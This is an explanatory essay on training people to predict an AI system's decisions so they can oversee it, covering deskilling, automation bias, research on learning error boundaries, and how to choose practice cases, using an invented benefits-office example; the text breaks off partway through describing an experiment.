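# Training people to predict an AI system's decisions, and the risks of over-reliance and deskilling

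## Why train people to predict an AI system's decisions?

Prediction training prepares future overseers, the people responsible for checking, correcting or overruling an AI system's decisions. A trainee reads the file of a case the system has already decided, predicts the decision, and then sees what it was. The law increasingly requires overseers. Under the European Union's AI Act, organisations that use high-risk AI systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that the Act does not specify how those people keep their competence once the AI system does the routine work.

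That omission matters because of how organisations divide work between people and AI. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for handing tasks to AI agents, describes the usual pattern, in which the AI handles the frequent, simple cases and people step in only for complicated exceptions and failures. They remain accountable for the outcome but no longer get the daily practice that would prepare them to handle an exception. Newcomers are worse off because, in many occupations, people became experts by working through the simple cases.

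Roberts and Wilkins (2026) argue in *The training crisis* that document review, legal research and first drafts were how junior lawyers at law firms learned the job. A first-year associate who reads thousands of contracts learns what a normal clause looks like and where to look for risks. Firms need trained lawyers, but no single firm has much reason to preserve that work when it can hire lawyers trained elsewhere. If every firm reasons this way, nobody does the training. AI errors are also getting harder to spot, because a plausible but slightly wrong clause is harder to catch than an invented citation. Roberts and Wilkins base their essay on observation of the profession, not measurement, and they concede that nobody has shown that exhausted associates reading documents late at night were learning efficiently.

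An invented benefits office makes the problem easier to compute with. Its AI system decides 100,000 claims a year. Of these, 1,000 are rare cases, that is, cases of a kind that seldom occurs and that the system handles less reliably (a claimant with earnings in two countries, say). The system is right on 98% of ordinary claims and 70% of rare ones. Before anyone reviews its decisions, the year looks like this:

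| Kind of claim | Claims a year | System is right on | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99,000 | 98% | 1,980 |
| Rare | 1,000 | 70% | 300 |
| All | 100,000 | 97.7% | 2,280 |

A rare claim is fifteen times as likely to be decided wrongly as an ordinary one, but 87% of the errors, 1,980 in all, are in ordinary claims. The office's overseers will miss all of those if they check only rare claims, and if they check every claim, they will be looking for errors that occur in about one decision in 44.

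### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why people do such jobs badly, and concerns chemical plants and cockpits. It begins with an engineer who designs an automatic control system, regards the human operator as unreliable, and automates whatever can be automated. The operator keeps the tasks that the engineer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that nobody designed as a job. The operator mostly monitors the automatic system and takes over when it fails.

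Taking over from an automated system requires skill. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. These physical skills decay without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may now perform like an inexperienced one. Operators also usually take over when something has gone wrong with the process, which calls for more skill than normal operation does.

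It also requires knowledge. According to Bainbridge, people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on how well it worked. They therefore retain little from classroom instruction without practical exercises. This leads to a concern about later generations of operators, which Bainbridge reports as a concern in the field, not as a finding. The first people to monitor an automated plant are its former manual operators, and the plant is "riding on their skills", but their successors will never have run it by hand. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but somebody called in to an emergency doesn't have time to do that.

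Operators struggle to just monitor the computer and call for help. Studies of vigilance found that when very little happens, even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic problem is that the organisation installed the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, but asks the operator to confirm that it decides well. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", since the operator can at most judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

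She recommends that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, if that isn't possible, practice on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Perhaps the final irony, she writes, is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the largest investment in training.

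Not all of this applies to a benefits office. A caseworker can usually spend an afternoon on a difficult file, while a plant operator may have only minutes, and casework involves no manual control like operating a valve. The points about knowledge and monitoring do apply, and recent writers have taken them up. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the irony to AI agents and adds that users may never develop the basic skills. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, goes further and argues that better AI can weaken oversight.

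Gan and Gan propose a mechanism for that last claim. They model an organisation that chooses how much human checking skill to maintain alongside an automated checker. When the checker is good, extra human skill removes fewer additional errors, so the organisation maintains less of it. In their numerical illustration, an organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for one with the weakest. When the checker first fails, the organisation with the best checker detects only 21.5%, compared with 75.0% for the other. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and don't describe a real workplace. Gan and Gan also note that the effect may not appear with tools that make expert interpretation more valuable. The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it, which suggests that expertise can decline without anyone being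 careless.

### Three ways to end up without the skill

Medical educators distinguish three ways this can go wrong. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) lists them as deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling, terms that *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits to Berzin and Topol. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse, as when a caseworker in the benefits office can no longer work out an entitlement unaided. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because the AI system did the work from the start, so a new recruit never learns to work out entitlements. Mis-skilling is learning the AI system's errors as if they were correct practice. For example, a recruit might infer a nonexistent rule from the system's refusals and confidently get entitlements wrong.

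The distinction matters in practice because deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling are not equally easy to notice. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which concerns medical training, calls deskilling the most visible of the three because earlier assessments showed competence and later ones show a decline. The remedy is, in principle, just to give people the practice back. A never-skilled recruit has no earlier score for comparison, and a mis-skilled one may look excellent to any manager who measures staff by how often they agree with the system.

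Career stage only partly separates these terms. *AI In Dental Education* places never-skilling in formative training and deskilling among experienced clinicians, but *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that mis-skilling can happen at any career stage. Expertise is also uneven, so a clinician with decades of general experience may meet a presentation for which they have no mental pattern. In the same way, a caseworker with twenty years' experience can be a beginner on the thousand rare claims.

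How often any of this happens is an empirical question. Gan and Gan cite declines in unaided performance among professionals in colonoscopy and aviation, but they cite no study that isolates the cause. The results for novices are mixed and need separate discussion.

### Consulting people on a random few decisions

One proposal needs very little human time. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes it in an essay on Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* page. The idea dates from September 2016 at the latest, since Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, lists a recommended grant of $50,000 for a project on it. Each time the system needs human feedback, it predicts what a person would say and acts on that prediction. With a small probability, say 0.001%, it also consults a person, who may take as long as they like. This reverses prediction training, in which people predict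 the machine. Christiano would keep the probability above zero because the predictor needs training data and the people need practice, which he calls "keeping us sharp". He considers the need for practice a very weak requirement, since one person could cover thousands of machines and review a few decisions a day or a month. He also thinks that overseers need no extensive training in advance, because they can learn about a decision when the system asks. The benefits office shows how much this assumes. At 0.001%, its system would consult a person roughly once a year, and on a rare claim roughly once a century. Even if enough offices were pooled to give that person ten claims a day, a rare one would turn up only every ten working days. The proposal does not explain how the few people consulted would stay able to answer.

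### The two stages

The two-stage training is one possible answer. In stage one, the trainee opens a past claim as it stood when the system decided it, with the decision hidden. The trainee predicts the decision, and might also note how confident they are and which facts they think led to it. Then they see what the system decided. If the office knows the correct outcome from an appeal or an expert's review, it should show that too, because the system decides 30% of rare claims incorrectly.

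The practice cases are a weighted sample, so some kinds of case appear more often than in ordinary work. A random batch of 200 past claims would contain about two rare cases and four or five errors, too few to learn much from. Bainbridge warned against making a live system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A weighted sample raises the failure rate only during training, although trainees still have to learn somehow that the real rate is lower.

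Over many such cases, the trainee should build a mental model of what the AI system does and where it fails. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, counts understanding a system's behaviour and error modes among the competences that oversight increasingly requires.

In stage two, the trainee moves to live work and shadows an experienced caseworker on the rare cases that still reach people, before handling such cases alone. These cases have no stored answer to check against. The trainee watches the expert decide which rule applies, what further evidence to request and whether to overrule the system. The trainee is now studying the claim itself rather than how the system behaves. Medical residency is similar. Brookings' *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model* describes senior physicians who coach residents through cases, explain their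 reasoning and gradually grant autonomy.

One reason for this order is that experts' teaching is scarce and past decisions are plentiful. Spitzer, Kühl and Goutier (2022), in *Training Novices*, start from the fact that experts are leaving organisations and that having the remaining ones train novices takes a lot of time and money. The benefits office has at most a thousand rare claims a year that an expert can use for demonstrations, but it has 100,000 past decisions on file, each with the system's answer attached. Prediction training uses these past decisions first and saves the experts for what only they can teach. It also lets trainees use their knowledge and get feedback, both of which Bainbridge thought knowledge depends on, without waiting for the system to fail.

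One reason to doubt the value of stage one is that the trainee never decides a claim on its merits. *Intelligent AI Delegation* favors routing real tasks to junior staff at the edge of their ability over having people passively shadow AI agents, though routing real claims to juniors would lose the office some of the speed it bought the system for. Prediction is less passive than watching, since the trainee has to commit to an answer, but it is still practice at a different task from the one the recruit has lost. Roberts and Wilkins doubt that any exercise teaches quite what live work does when a client's money or freedom is at stake, and observe that pilots must be co-pilots first, however many simulator hours they have. These are reasons to follow stage one with stage two.

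Judging whether such training works requires a few more terms. Over-reliance is accepting the AI system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself, is one cause of over-reliance, but a caseworker who checks diligently and no longer knows the rules will accept the same wrong refusal. The catch rate is the share of the system's errors that an overseer detects, so an overseer who finds 570 of the 2,280 errors has a catch rate of 25%. Independent judgement is the ability to decide without the AI system and without simply repeating its errors.

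Skill at prediction guarantees none of these. A trainee could forecast all 100,000 decisions perfectly and still catch none of the system's errors, because they assume every decision they forecast is correct.

There is no known original proposal for pairing the two stages, and no known trial has taken trainees through both, though such a proposal or trial may exist under another name. Stage one most closely resembles the onboarding method in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021). Before an AI system goes into use, its future users make predictions on selected cases, get feedback on their own performance and the AI's, and write down a lesson about when to trust it. According to MIT's account of the research, the method pairs cases where users should rely on the AI with similar ones where they should not. But it is meant to teach people when to take advice on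 decisions they still make themselves, whereas the benefits office's system has already decided.

*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, offers a different kind of evidence about stage one. Novices who practised on scans marked with an AI system's estimate of malignancy later outperformed a control group at reading scans unaided. They didn't have to predict the estimate before seeing it, and an estimate is not a verified diagnosis, so the result supports learning from a good system's outputs more than it supports prediction training.

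## Can people learn to predict an AI system, and do they then decide better?

Predicting an AI system's decisions, predicting when it will be wrong, and making better decisions with its help are different abilities, and having one doesn't guarantee the others. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, distinguish a system's decision boundary from its error boundary. The decision boundary divides cases by the answer the system gives, such as approve or refuse. The error boundary divides them by whether that answer is correct.

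Prediction training gives people practice at anticipating what the system will decide, but overseers mostly need to know when its decisions are wrong. A trainee in the benefits office who expects the system to refuse a claim has predicted an error only if they also know that the claimant is entitled.

### Scoring each ability

The obvious score is the percentage of correct answers, which misleads when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose the office's system approves 95% of claims. A trainee who always says "approve", without opening a file, will predict 95% of its decisions correctly. Every one of these abilities has a shortcut like this:

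| Ability | Shortcut | Raw score | A more revealing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the decision | Always say "approve" | 95% | Average of the scores on approvals and on refusals: 50% |
| Predicting errors | Always say "the system is right" | 97.7% | Catch rate: 0% |
| Deciding with the system's help | Accept every decision | 97.7% | Errors removed, compared with the system alone: none |

Raw scores can also rank people in the wrong order. For example, an overseer might flag the system's decisions on 2,570 of the year's 100,000 claims as probably wrong, and be right about 570 of them. The overseer has missed 1,710 errors and raised 2,000 false alarms, so 96.3% of their judgements about the system are correct. A colleague who flags nothing scores higher, at 97.7%, despite catching none of the errors, while the overseer catches 25% of them. The catch rate needs to be reported alongside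 the number of false alarms, because anyone can get a perfect catch rate by flagging everything.

Even with a good catch rate, an overseer improves decisions only by deciding the flagged claims more accurately than the system did. If the overseer gets 80% of the 2,570 flagged claims right, 514 will be wrong. Adding the 1,710 missed errors gives 2,224, only 56 fewer than the system made alone. If the overseer gets 75% right, the office ends up with more errors than if nobody had checked.

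### How simple and regular errors must be

Bansal and colleagues tested whether people can learn an error boundary. They built a game in which an assembly-line worker decides whether objects are defective. For each object, an AI system called Marvin recommends an answer, and the worker either accepts it or presses a "compute" button to get the correct one. Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents, and computing pays nothing. The researchers randomly generated the rule for which objects were defective, so nobody could learn to do the task themselves, and people could score well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

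People did learn, and over successive rounds the average worker's earnings moved closer to those of a player who knew the error boundary from the start. One worker played with a Marvin that was wrong on every small circle, whatever its colour. The worker lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on those. After more losses on small blue circles, the worker learned to override Marvin on them too, but later accepted a wrong answer on a red one again. The worker did not settle on overriding Marvin for small circles of any colour until about round 45. Before that, the worker's mental model was too narrow, but a mental model can also be too broad, as when someone distrusts Marvin on every small object.

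The researchers then made the errors harder to describe. Workers scored higher when Marvin failed on one combination of two features (red squares, say) than when it failed on two such combinations (red squares and small circles). Their scores generally fell when objects had more visible features, because each error then had more possible explanations. For a given number of features, workers scored higher when the combination was more specific.

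How consistently Marvin's errors followed the pattern also mattered. In some versions, Marvin was always right outside the error pattern but wrong only 85% or 70% of the time inside it. Workers found these versions harder, but the share choosing the best action still rose towards 100%. When Marvin was wrong 85% of the time inside the pattern and 15% of the time outside it, the share stayed close to 50%.

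The payoffs may explain part of that last result. Outside the pattern, accepting Marvin's answer earned an average of only 1 cent a round (85% of 4 cents, minus 15% of 16), compared with 4 cents when Marvin was always right there. In the 1-cent case, a worker who computed every answer gave up little, so the experiment can't fully separate workers who failed to learn from those who weren't interested in a small gain. Each condition had 25 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam, which would also remove people who tried and failed, so the results probably overstate people's ability to learn.

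The errors of the benefits office's system are less regular than those of any version of Marvin. The system is wrong on 30% of rare claims and 2% of ordinary ones, so a trainee who has correctly learned to distrust claims with earnings in two countries will still see it get most of them right. Knowing to distrust these claims also has limited value, because most of the errors are in ordinary claims, where there may be no pattern a person can see.

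Bansal and colleagues give several reasons why errors can look irregular. A model may follow a simpler general rule that gets some unusual cases wrong. It may use information that the person doesn't have, so it may treat two cases differently even though they look identical to the person. The outcome may also be partly random, in which case further practice won't help. They recommend choosing systems whose errors are simple and regular, even if they are slightly less accurate, and suggest that people could cope with more complex errors if a scratchpad recorded the ones seen so far. An overseer in the benefits office could likewise consult a written list of known failures instead of remembering them all.

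The game doesn't show whether learning an error boundary would improve real decisions, because workers only had to know when to press the compute button, which always gave the correct answer. The overseer who distrusts a refusal has to work out the entitlement without such a button.

### Predicting an image classifier

Practice with a real classifier has had weaker results. In an experiment by Bos and colleagues (2019), people did not learn to predict an image classifier's performance over several trials, according to a follow-up by some of the same researchers. Participants also tended to assume that the classifier worked like their own vision. The follow-up, *Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022), tested whether extra information would help.

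Their procedure closely resembles the first stage of the proposed training. The 149 participants saw an image, said whether it was about baseball, predicted whether the classifier would label it as baseball, and then saw the classifier's label. They did this for three blocks of 20 images. The control group saw only the image. In the second and third blocks, the other group also saw the image's four nearest neighbours, the images most similar to it in the features the classifier used.

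The average number of correct predictions in each block was:

| Group | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Image and neighbours | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

The neighbours helped, and the difference between the groups in the last block is too large to be due to chance. But the classifier was right on exactly 14 images in every block, so anyone who always predicted that it would be right would score 14. After 60 images with feedback, the better group averaged 14.3 and the control group averaged less than 14.

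The control group would have scored higher if it had not tried to predict errors. Its members labelled about 98% of the images correctly themselves, so they could have scored nearly 14 by giving their own label as the prediction every time. When they predicted a different label, they were expecting the classifier to make a mistake, and overall these predictions lowered their scores. Some participants noticed useful patterns, such as that the field and the players' uniforms mattered more than bats and gloves, while others reported only growing confusion.

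Seeing neighbours also made participants less accurate when they labelled images themselves. Their accuracy fell from 98.9% in the first block to 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two, while the control group's stayed at about 98%. Many of the neighbours belonged to the other category, and Glasgow and colleagues suggest that seeing them changed how people perceived the image itself. By the last block, this group was predicting 1.5 more images correctly than the control group but mislabelling about one more. For overseers, that loss would outweigh the gain, because they need their own reading of a case to check the system's. Whether prediction training teaches people to copy a system's errors is a separate question, but the drop in labelling accuracy is a reason to measure people's unaided judgement before and after training.

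The results don't rule out learning with more practice. Participants saw only sixty images and got no explanation of the classifier's errors. The researchers chose difficult images, and the classifier was right on only 70% of them, compared with more than 90% of images in general. Errors were therefore overrepresented, as they would be in prediction training. The onboarding method that MIT News describes tries to teach people more directly when the AI is likely to be wrong.

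### Are people easier to predict?

Overseers also supervise people, so it helps to know whether AI systems are harder to predict. *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) compared the two using a video game in which a player lands a spaceship between two flags. First, 119 students played 30 rounds. They then watched between half and three quarters of each recorded landing, some by an AI system and some by a human operator, and predicted whether it would succeed. They made 20 predictions about the AI system and 20 about the human operator, with money at stake.

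The researchers chose recordings in which the AI and the human each landed successfully 60% of the time. The students predicted about 59% of the AI's landings correctly and did about 9 percentage points better on the human's. The difference was similar when nobody told them whether a human or an AI was flying, so it didn't come from beliefs about AI. Kandul and colleagues attribute the difference to flying style. People usually tried to steady the ship above the landing pad and then descend, while the AI tended to leave the area between the flags and slide back along the ground.

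Here too, a student who always predicted success would have been right 60% of the time, slightly more often than the students were about the AI. But the students had some ability to tell the AI's failures from its successes. When they knew that the AI was flying, they foresaw 54% of its failures and wrongly expected failure on 38% of its successes, whereas someone who always predicted success would have foreseen no failures. They did better with the human operator, where the figures were 66% and 30%, and the gap between them was more than twice as wide.

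The students didn't notice this difference, and when asked how many landings they had predicted correctly, they gave similar estimates for the AI and the human. Students who were better at the game were no better at predicting either one, but they were more confident. Those who landed 10 percentage points more of their own flights estimated their prediction score to be about 2 points higher. A skilled caseworker therefore may not automatically understand the system, though the study is a weak test of expertise because most students never landed the ship.

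The experiment does not show whether training works, since the students got no feedback between predictions. It also involved only one AI and one kind of task. Kandul and colleagues cite earlier research in which people predicted image classifiers well but did much less well with systems playing complex strategy games. Glasgow's results show that even image classifiers can be hard to predict when the images are difficult.

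### Practice at disagreeing with an AI

In the experiments so far, every prediction has a correct answer, but many overseers work without one. Since 2016, staff who screen reports of possible child maltreatment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used an algorithm called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), it estimates the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The staff, however, are deciding whether to investigate the report. A child may need help now even if no judge will ever order a removal, so a screener who investigates despite a low score doesn't necessarily think the score is wrong.

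*Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) reports that workers using this tool had little or no opportunity to learn about it or how to work with it. The researchers were designing training materials with the workers. In *Training Towards Critical Use* (2023), Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues then ran a randomised online experiment on child-maltreatment screening to test whether practice could help novices.

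They first replace the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which compares each decision with a known correct answer. Their alternative, "critical use", is a person's ability to weigh an AI's prediction against knowledge the AI lacks. In maltreatment screening, some of that knowledge comes from the written account of the case, which the AI model in the experiment couldn't use. In Bansal's game, by contrast, the AI had access to everything the worker could see.

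The novices practised making screening decisions with the AI's help, faster than real work would allow and with no real child at risk. Their disagreements with the AI came to resemble those of experienced workers. Kawakami and colleagues also found, from the novices' explanations of their decisions, that the novices had used the written accounts to learn when to rely on the AI.

This is encouraging because inexperienced people seem to have picked up a skill that normally takes years on the job. In their explanations, the novices cited specific facts that the AI didn't have, which suggests that they didn't reach the right rate of disagreement just by becoming more suspicious of it in general. A benefits office could try something similar by giving trainees the whole file, including letters and notes that the system never processed, and asking which facts the system might have missed.

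The resemblance doesn't prove that the novices made better decisions, because experienced workers can share the same mistakes. Suppose that experts in the benefits office overrule the system on 400 of 1,000 rare claims, correcting 200 of its 300 errors but also overturning 200 of its 700 correct decisions. The office then gets 700 rare claims right, as many as the system did alone. A trainee who learned to overrule the same 400 claims would match the experts without improving on the system's accuracy.

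Experts may also disagree with a system for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy, such as what their managers expect or which mistakes get them into trouble. The evidence would be stronger if trained novices disagreed with the system on the same cases as the experts, for reasons that an independent reviewer judged sound, and if later events supported their judgments. Later events are worth measuring in child protection, though they are an imperfect guide because a decision to investigate can itself affect whether a court removes the child. Rittenhouse and co-authors, in a paper accepted in 2026, found smaller racial disparities in both screening decisions and removals from home after Allegheny County introduced its tool. That finding concerns the tool's effect on decisions, not whether training improves them.

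Kawakami's novices also practised making decisions rather than predicting the AI's output. If they improved because they weighed the facts of each case and reached a decision, practice at predicting the AI might not produce the same improvement. To test this directly, researchers could have some trainees predict the AI's answers and others decide the cases for the same number of hours, then compare the two groups' decisions on new cases.

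Experience with AI tools in general may help somewhat. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared 78 clinicians who had used a clinical decision support tool with 181 who hadn't. Both groups were less accurate with the experiment's AI than without it, by 9 percentage points for the experienced clinicians and 12 for the others. When the AI withheld its answer on some cases, which is called selective prediction, the experienced clinicians recovered all 9 points, but the others recovered only 3. The false negative rate was also higher than when clinicians worked alone, by 2 points for the experienced group and 13 for the others.

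Nobody assigned these clinicians to gain experience, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as seniority or specialty. Experience didn't prevent the initial loss of accuracy. It seems to have helped most when the AI gave no answer and clinicians had to decide for themselves, which is a different skill from recognizing when the AI's answer is wrong.

### When the system changes

An accurate mental model can go out of date when developers replace an AI system with a new version. The new version may make fewer errors overall but make some of them on the kinds of cases where overseers have learned to trust the system.

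Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, measure an update's compatibility as the percentage of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They found that a more accurate but incompatible update can make the person and the AI perform worse together. On three high-stakes classification tasks, standard machine learning methods did not produce compatible updates.

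A better system can lead to worse results. In the benefits office, suppose the overseers know where the system tends to fail and catch half of its 2,280 errors, leaving 1,140. A new version makes only 1,800 errors, 800 on claims the old version got wrong and 1,000 on claims it got right. The overseers still catch half of the 800 but none of the 1,000, because they have learned not to look for errors there. That leaves 1,400 errors, 260 more than before.

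| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the system | 2,280 | 1,800 |
| Errors caught | 1,140 | 400 |
| Errors remaining | 1,140 | 1,400 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 22% |

The new version makes 480 fewer errors than the old one, but the office's final decisions contain 260 more errors. The overseers will also waste time on claims that the new version gets right. By Bansal's measure, the update is 99% compatible, because the new version gets wrong only 1,000 of the 97,720 claims that the old one got right. When a system is already accurate, even a highly compatible update can introduce enough new errors to cancel its benefit.

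As one remedy, Bansal and colleagues propose training the new version with an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right. A larger penalty makes the update more compatible but can reduce its accuracy. On the datasets they tested, the method produced updates that were more compatible than standard ones and still accurate.

The other remedy is to retrain the overseers. Prediction training is particularly vulnerable to updates because it uses past decisions as practice material, and after an update those decisions come from a system the office no longer uses. The office could run the new version on the old files and have overseers practise on the claims where the two versions disagree. In this example, there are 2,480 such claims out of 100,000, made up of 1,000 new errors and 1,480 old errors that the new version has fixed. Someone who knows the entitlement rules would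 still have to sort the new errors from the fixed ones.

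## Which past decisions should trainees practise on?

If a trainee in the benefits office has time for 200 past decisions, a random sample will contain, on average, only two rare claims and four or five errors. About 13% of trainees will see no rare claims at all, and 55% will never see the system get a rare claim wrong. A longer random sample isn't practical, because a trainee would have to read about 6,700 claims to see 20 errors on rare ones.

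To build a weighted sample instead, the office assigns every claim a weight and draws claims in proportion to it:

chance of drawing a claim = its weight ÷ the sum of all the weights

Suppose ordinary claims have a weight of 1 and rare claims a weight of 50. The 1,000 rare claims then contribute 50,000 of the total weight of 149,000, so about 34% of draws produce a rare claim. A batch of 200 contains about 67 rare claims and 133 ordinary ones. At the system's usual error rates, the trainee sees about 23 errors.

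Nearly all the extra errors are on rare claims, though. The trainee sees slightly fewer errors on ordinary claims than before, even though these make up 87% of the system's errors. If the office knew every wrong decision on file, it could weight those instead, giving each a weight of 10 and everything else a weight of 1. On average, 200 claims would contain:

| How the office draws the claims | Rare claims | Errors on rare claims | Errors on ordinary claims | All errors |
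|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Rare claims weighted 50 | 67 | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| Known errors weighted 10 | 6 | 5 | 33 | 38 |

Weighting known errors shows the trainee more of them, but it also distorts how often the system seems to get each kind of claim wrong. When the office weights rare claims, they appear more often, but the system still gets 30% of them wrong. When it weights errors, the system appears to get 81% of rare claims and 17% of ordinary ones wrong. A trainee who practised on that set could reasonably conclude that the system gets most claims with foreign earnings wrong. Weighting claims by something an overseer can see before knowing the right answer is therefore safer.

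### What the office has to know first

Rarity and known errors are two of several possible grounds for giving a claim more weight. Each requires different information and leaves something out:

| Ground for extra weight | What the office must know | What the sample tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | What kind of claim each one is | Errors on ordinary claims |
| Cost of an error | How much harm each kind of mistake does | Common mistakes that each do little harm |
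| Known errors | The correct outcome | Errors that nobody appealed or reviewed |
| Disagreement with experts | What an expert would decide on the same file | Errors that experts also make |
| Closeness to the decision boundary | The system's score for each claim | Errors the system makes with high confidence |

Rarity is the easiest criterion to use, since the office only has to label its claims by kind. But a kind of claim that nobody has thought to label gets no extra weight.

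Correct outcomes take much more work to establish. An expert has to review about 50 randomly chosen ordinary claims to find one error, compared with three or four rare claims. Appeals provide some outcomes without this extra work, but claimants appeal refusals and seldom appeal payments they weren't entitled to. A practice set built from appeals would therefore mostly teach trainees about wrongful refusals.

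Disagreements between the system and experts are easier to collect because nobody has to settle who was right. That also makes them risky to teach from, since half of them may be the experts' own mistakes, as in the earlier example of 400 overruled claims. The office therefore needs a second opinion before it can give trainees feedback.

Many systems give each claim a score and approve those above a cut-off. Claims near the cut-off are good practice for predicting decisions, because a small change in the facts would reverse the decision. The office can also find them without human review. They are less useful for learning where the system is wrong, because it can also make mistakes on claims far from the cut-off. For example, a system that has never learned the rule on foreign earnings may wrongly refuse a claim that includes them, with a score far below the cut-off.

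A wrongful refusal that leaves a family without income is worse than a small overpayment, so the office could weight each claim by its chance of error multiplied by the harm an error would do. Telling trainees which errors matter most may not be enough. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people searching for objects detected rare targets better when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal, but a target's frequency affected performance more than its reward did.

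*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures for deciding whether a group of cases is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of the system's errors that fall in the group. The error ratio is the number of wrong decisions in the group divided by the number of correct ones. Rare claims in the benefits office have a coverage of 13% (300 of 2,280 errors) and an error ratio of 0.43 (300 wrong to 700 right). Ordinary claims have a coverage of 87% but an error ratio of only 0.02, so a warning about all of them would be useless.

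Stringham and colleagues require an error ratio of at least 0.5 in their tests, meaning that the system is wrong in at least one of every three cases. The rare claims would narrowly fail this test. Stringham and colleagues stress that the right threshold depends on the stakes and that a highly accurate system may need a lower one. An office that insisted on a high error ratio could also overlook the group most worth practising on. Suppose that 400 of the errors on ordinary claims are among 2,000 claims from self-employed people. The error ratio there is only 0.25, but the group contains more errors than all the rare claims.

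### Choosing cases to suit the learner

Unlike these grounds, the onboarding method in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* takes into account what the trainee already knows. It selects the cases that should most improve that person's decisions about when to rely on an AI system.

It models the person as starting with a prior, which is a habit such as using the AI's answer whenever they think they are likely to be wrong themselves. For each teaching case, the person remembers the case, whether relying on the AI was the right choice, and a radius, which is how similar another case must be for the lesson to apply. When a new case arrives, the person recalls every teaching case whose radius covers it and goes with the majority, counting closer cases more. If no radius covers the new case, the person falls back on the prior.

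An algorithm uses this model to choose the teaching cases:

1. For each past case, it compares the person's expected error with the AI's and records which of them should decide.
2. It calculates how much error the modelled person would make across all the cases with no teaching.
3. It tries adding each possible case, with each allowed radius, and keeps the combination that reduces the error most.
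4. It repeats the previous step until the teaching set is large enough.

The algorithm recalculates after every choice, so it avoids picking claims that teach the same lesson. Suppose one claim with foreign earnings would prevent 40 errors, a second such claim would prevent 35, and a claim from a self-employed person would prevent 30. The algorithm picks the first foreign-earnings claim. If that claim already prevents 30 of the 35 errors the second would prevent, the second now adds only 5, so the algorithm picks the self-employed person's claim next.

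The researchers prove that this procedure achieves at least 63% of the error reduction possible with the best set of the same size. The proof assumes that every case within a radius calls for the same action. It also applies only to the modelled learner, so it doesn't show how much a real trainee will learn.

The algorithm also needs data on where people make mistakes. In a simulation with 30 teaching cases, a learner's accuracy came within 6.4 percentage points of the ideal when the algorithm had full information. The gap rose only slightly, to 6.9 points, when the algorithm lacked the learner's prior, but more than doubled, to 13.5 points, when it lacked data on where the learner made mistakes. An untaught learner was 16.7 points short. The benefits office therefore needs to keep records of claims that caseworkers decided unaided, and it stops producing those records once the system decides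 every claim.

A bigger problem is that the method assumes people's own skill at the task is fixed, but recruits are supposed to improve. If a recruit would get 60% of rare claims right and the system gets 70% right, the algorithm will generally teach the recruit to rely on the system for them. That would raise the recruit's accuracy today, but it is a bad lesson for someone training to overrule the system.

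Careful selection may also matter less as practice gets longer. In another simulation, which used images, four well-chosen cases raised the learner's accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%, while eight random cases produced 95.3%. With fourteen cases, simply spreading them across the different kinds of image worked as well as the algorithm, at 96.5%. The simulated learners followed the model perfectly, but the result suggests that an office with time for 200 cases should first make sure they cover every important kind of claim.

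The researchers then tested the method on 150 crowdworkers, in three groups of 50, who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The AI was simulated, and was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. The taught group worked through nine cases with feedback. Before writing a rule about when to use the AI, they also saw two contrasting cases from near the edge of the region where the rule applied, along with words typical of that region. In the test that followed, the AI was wrong on 8 of 15 questions. Workers had to either answer each question themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing the AI's answer.

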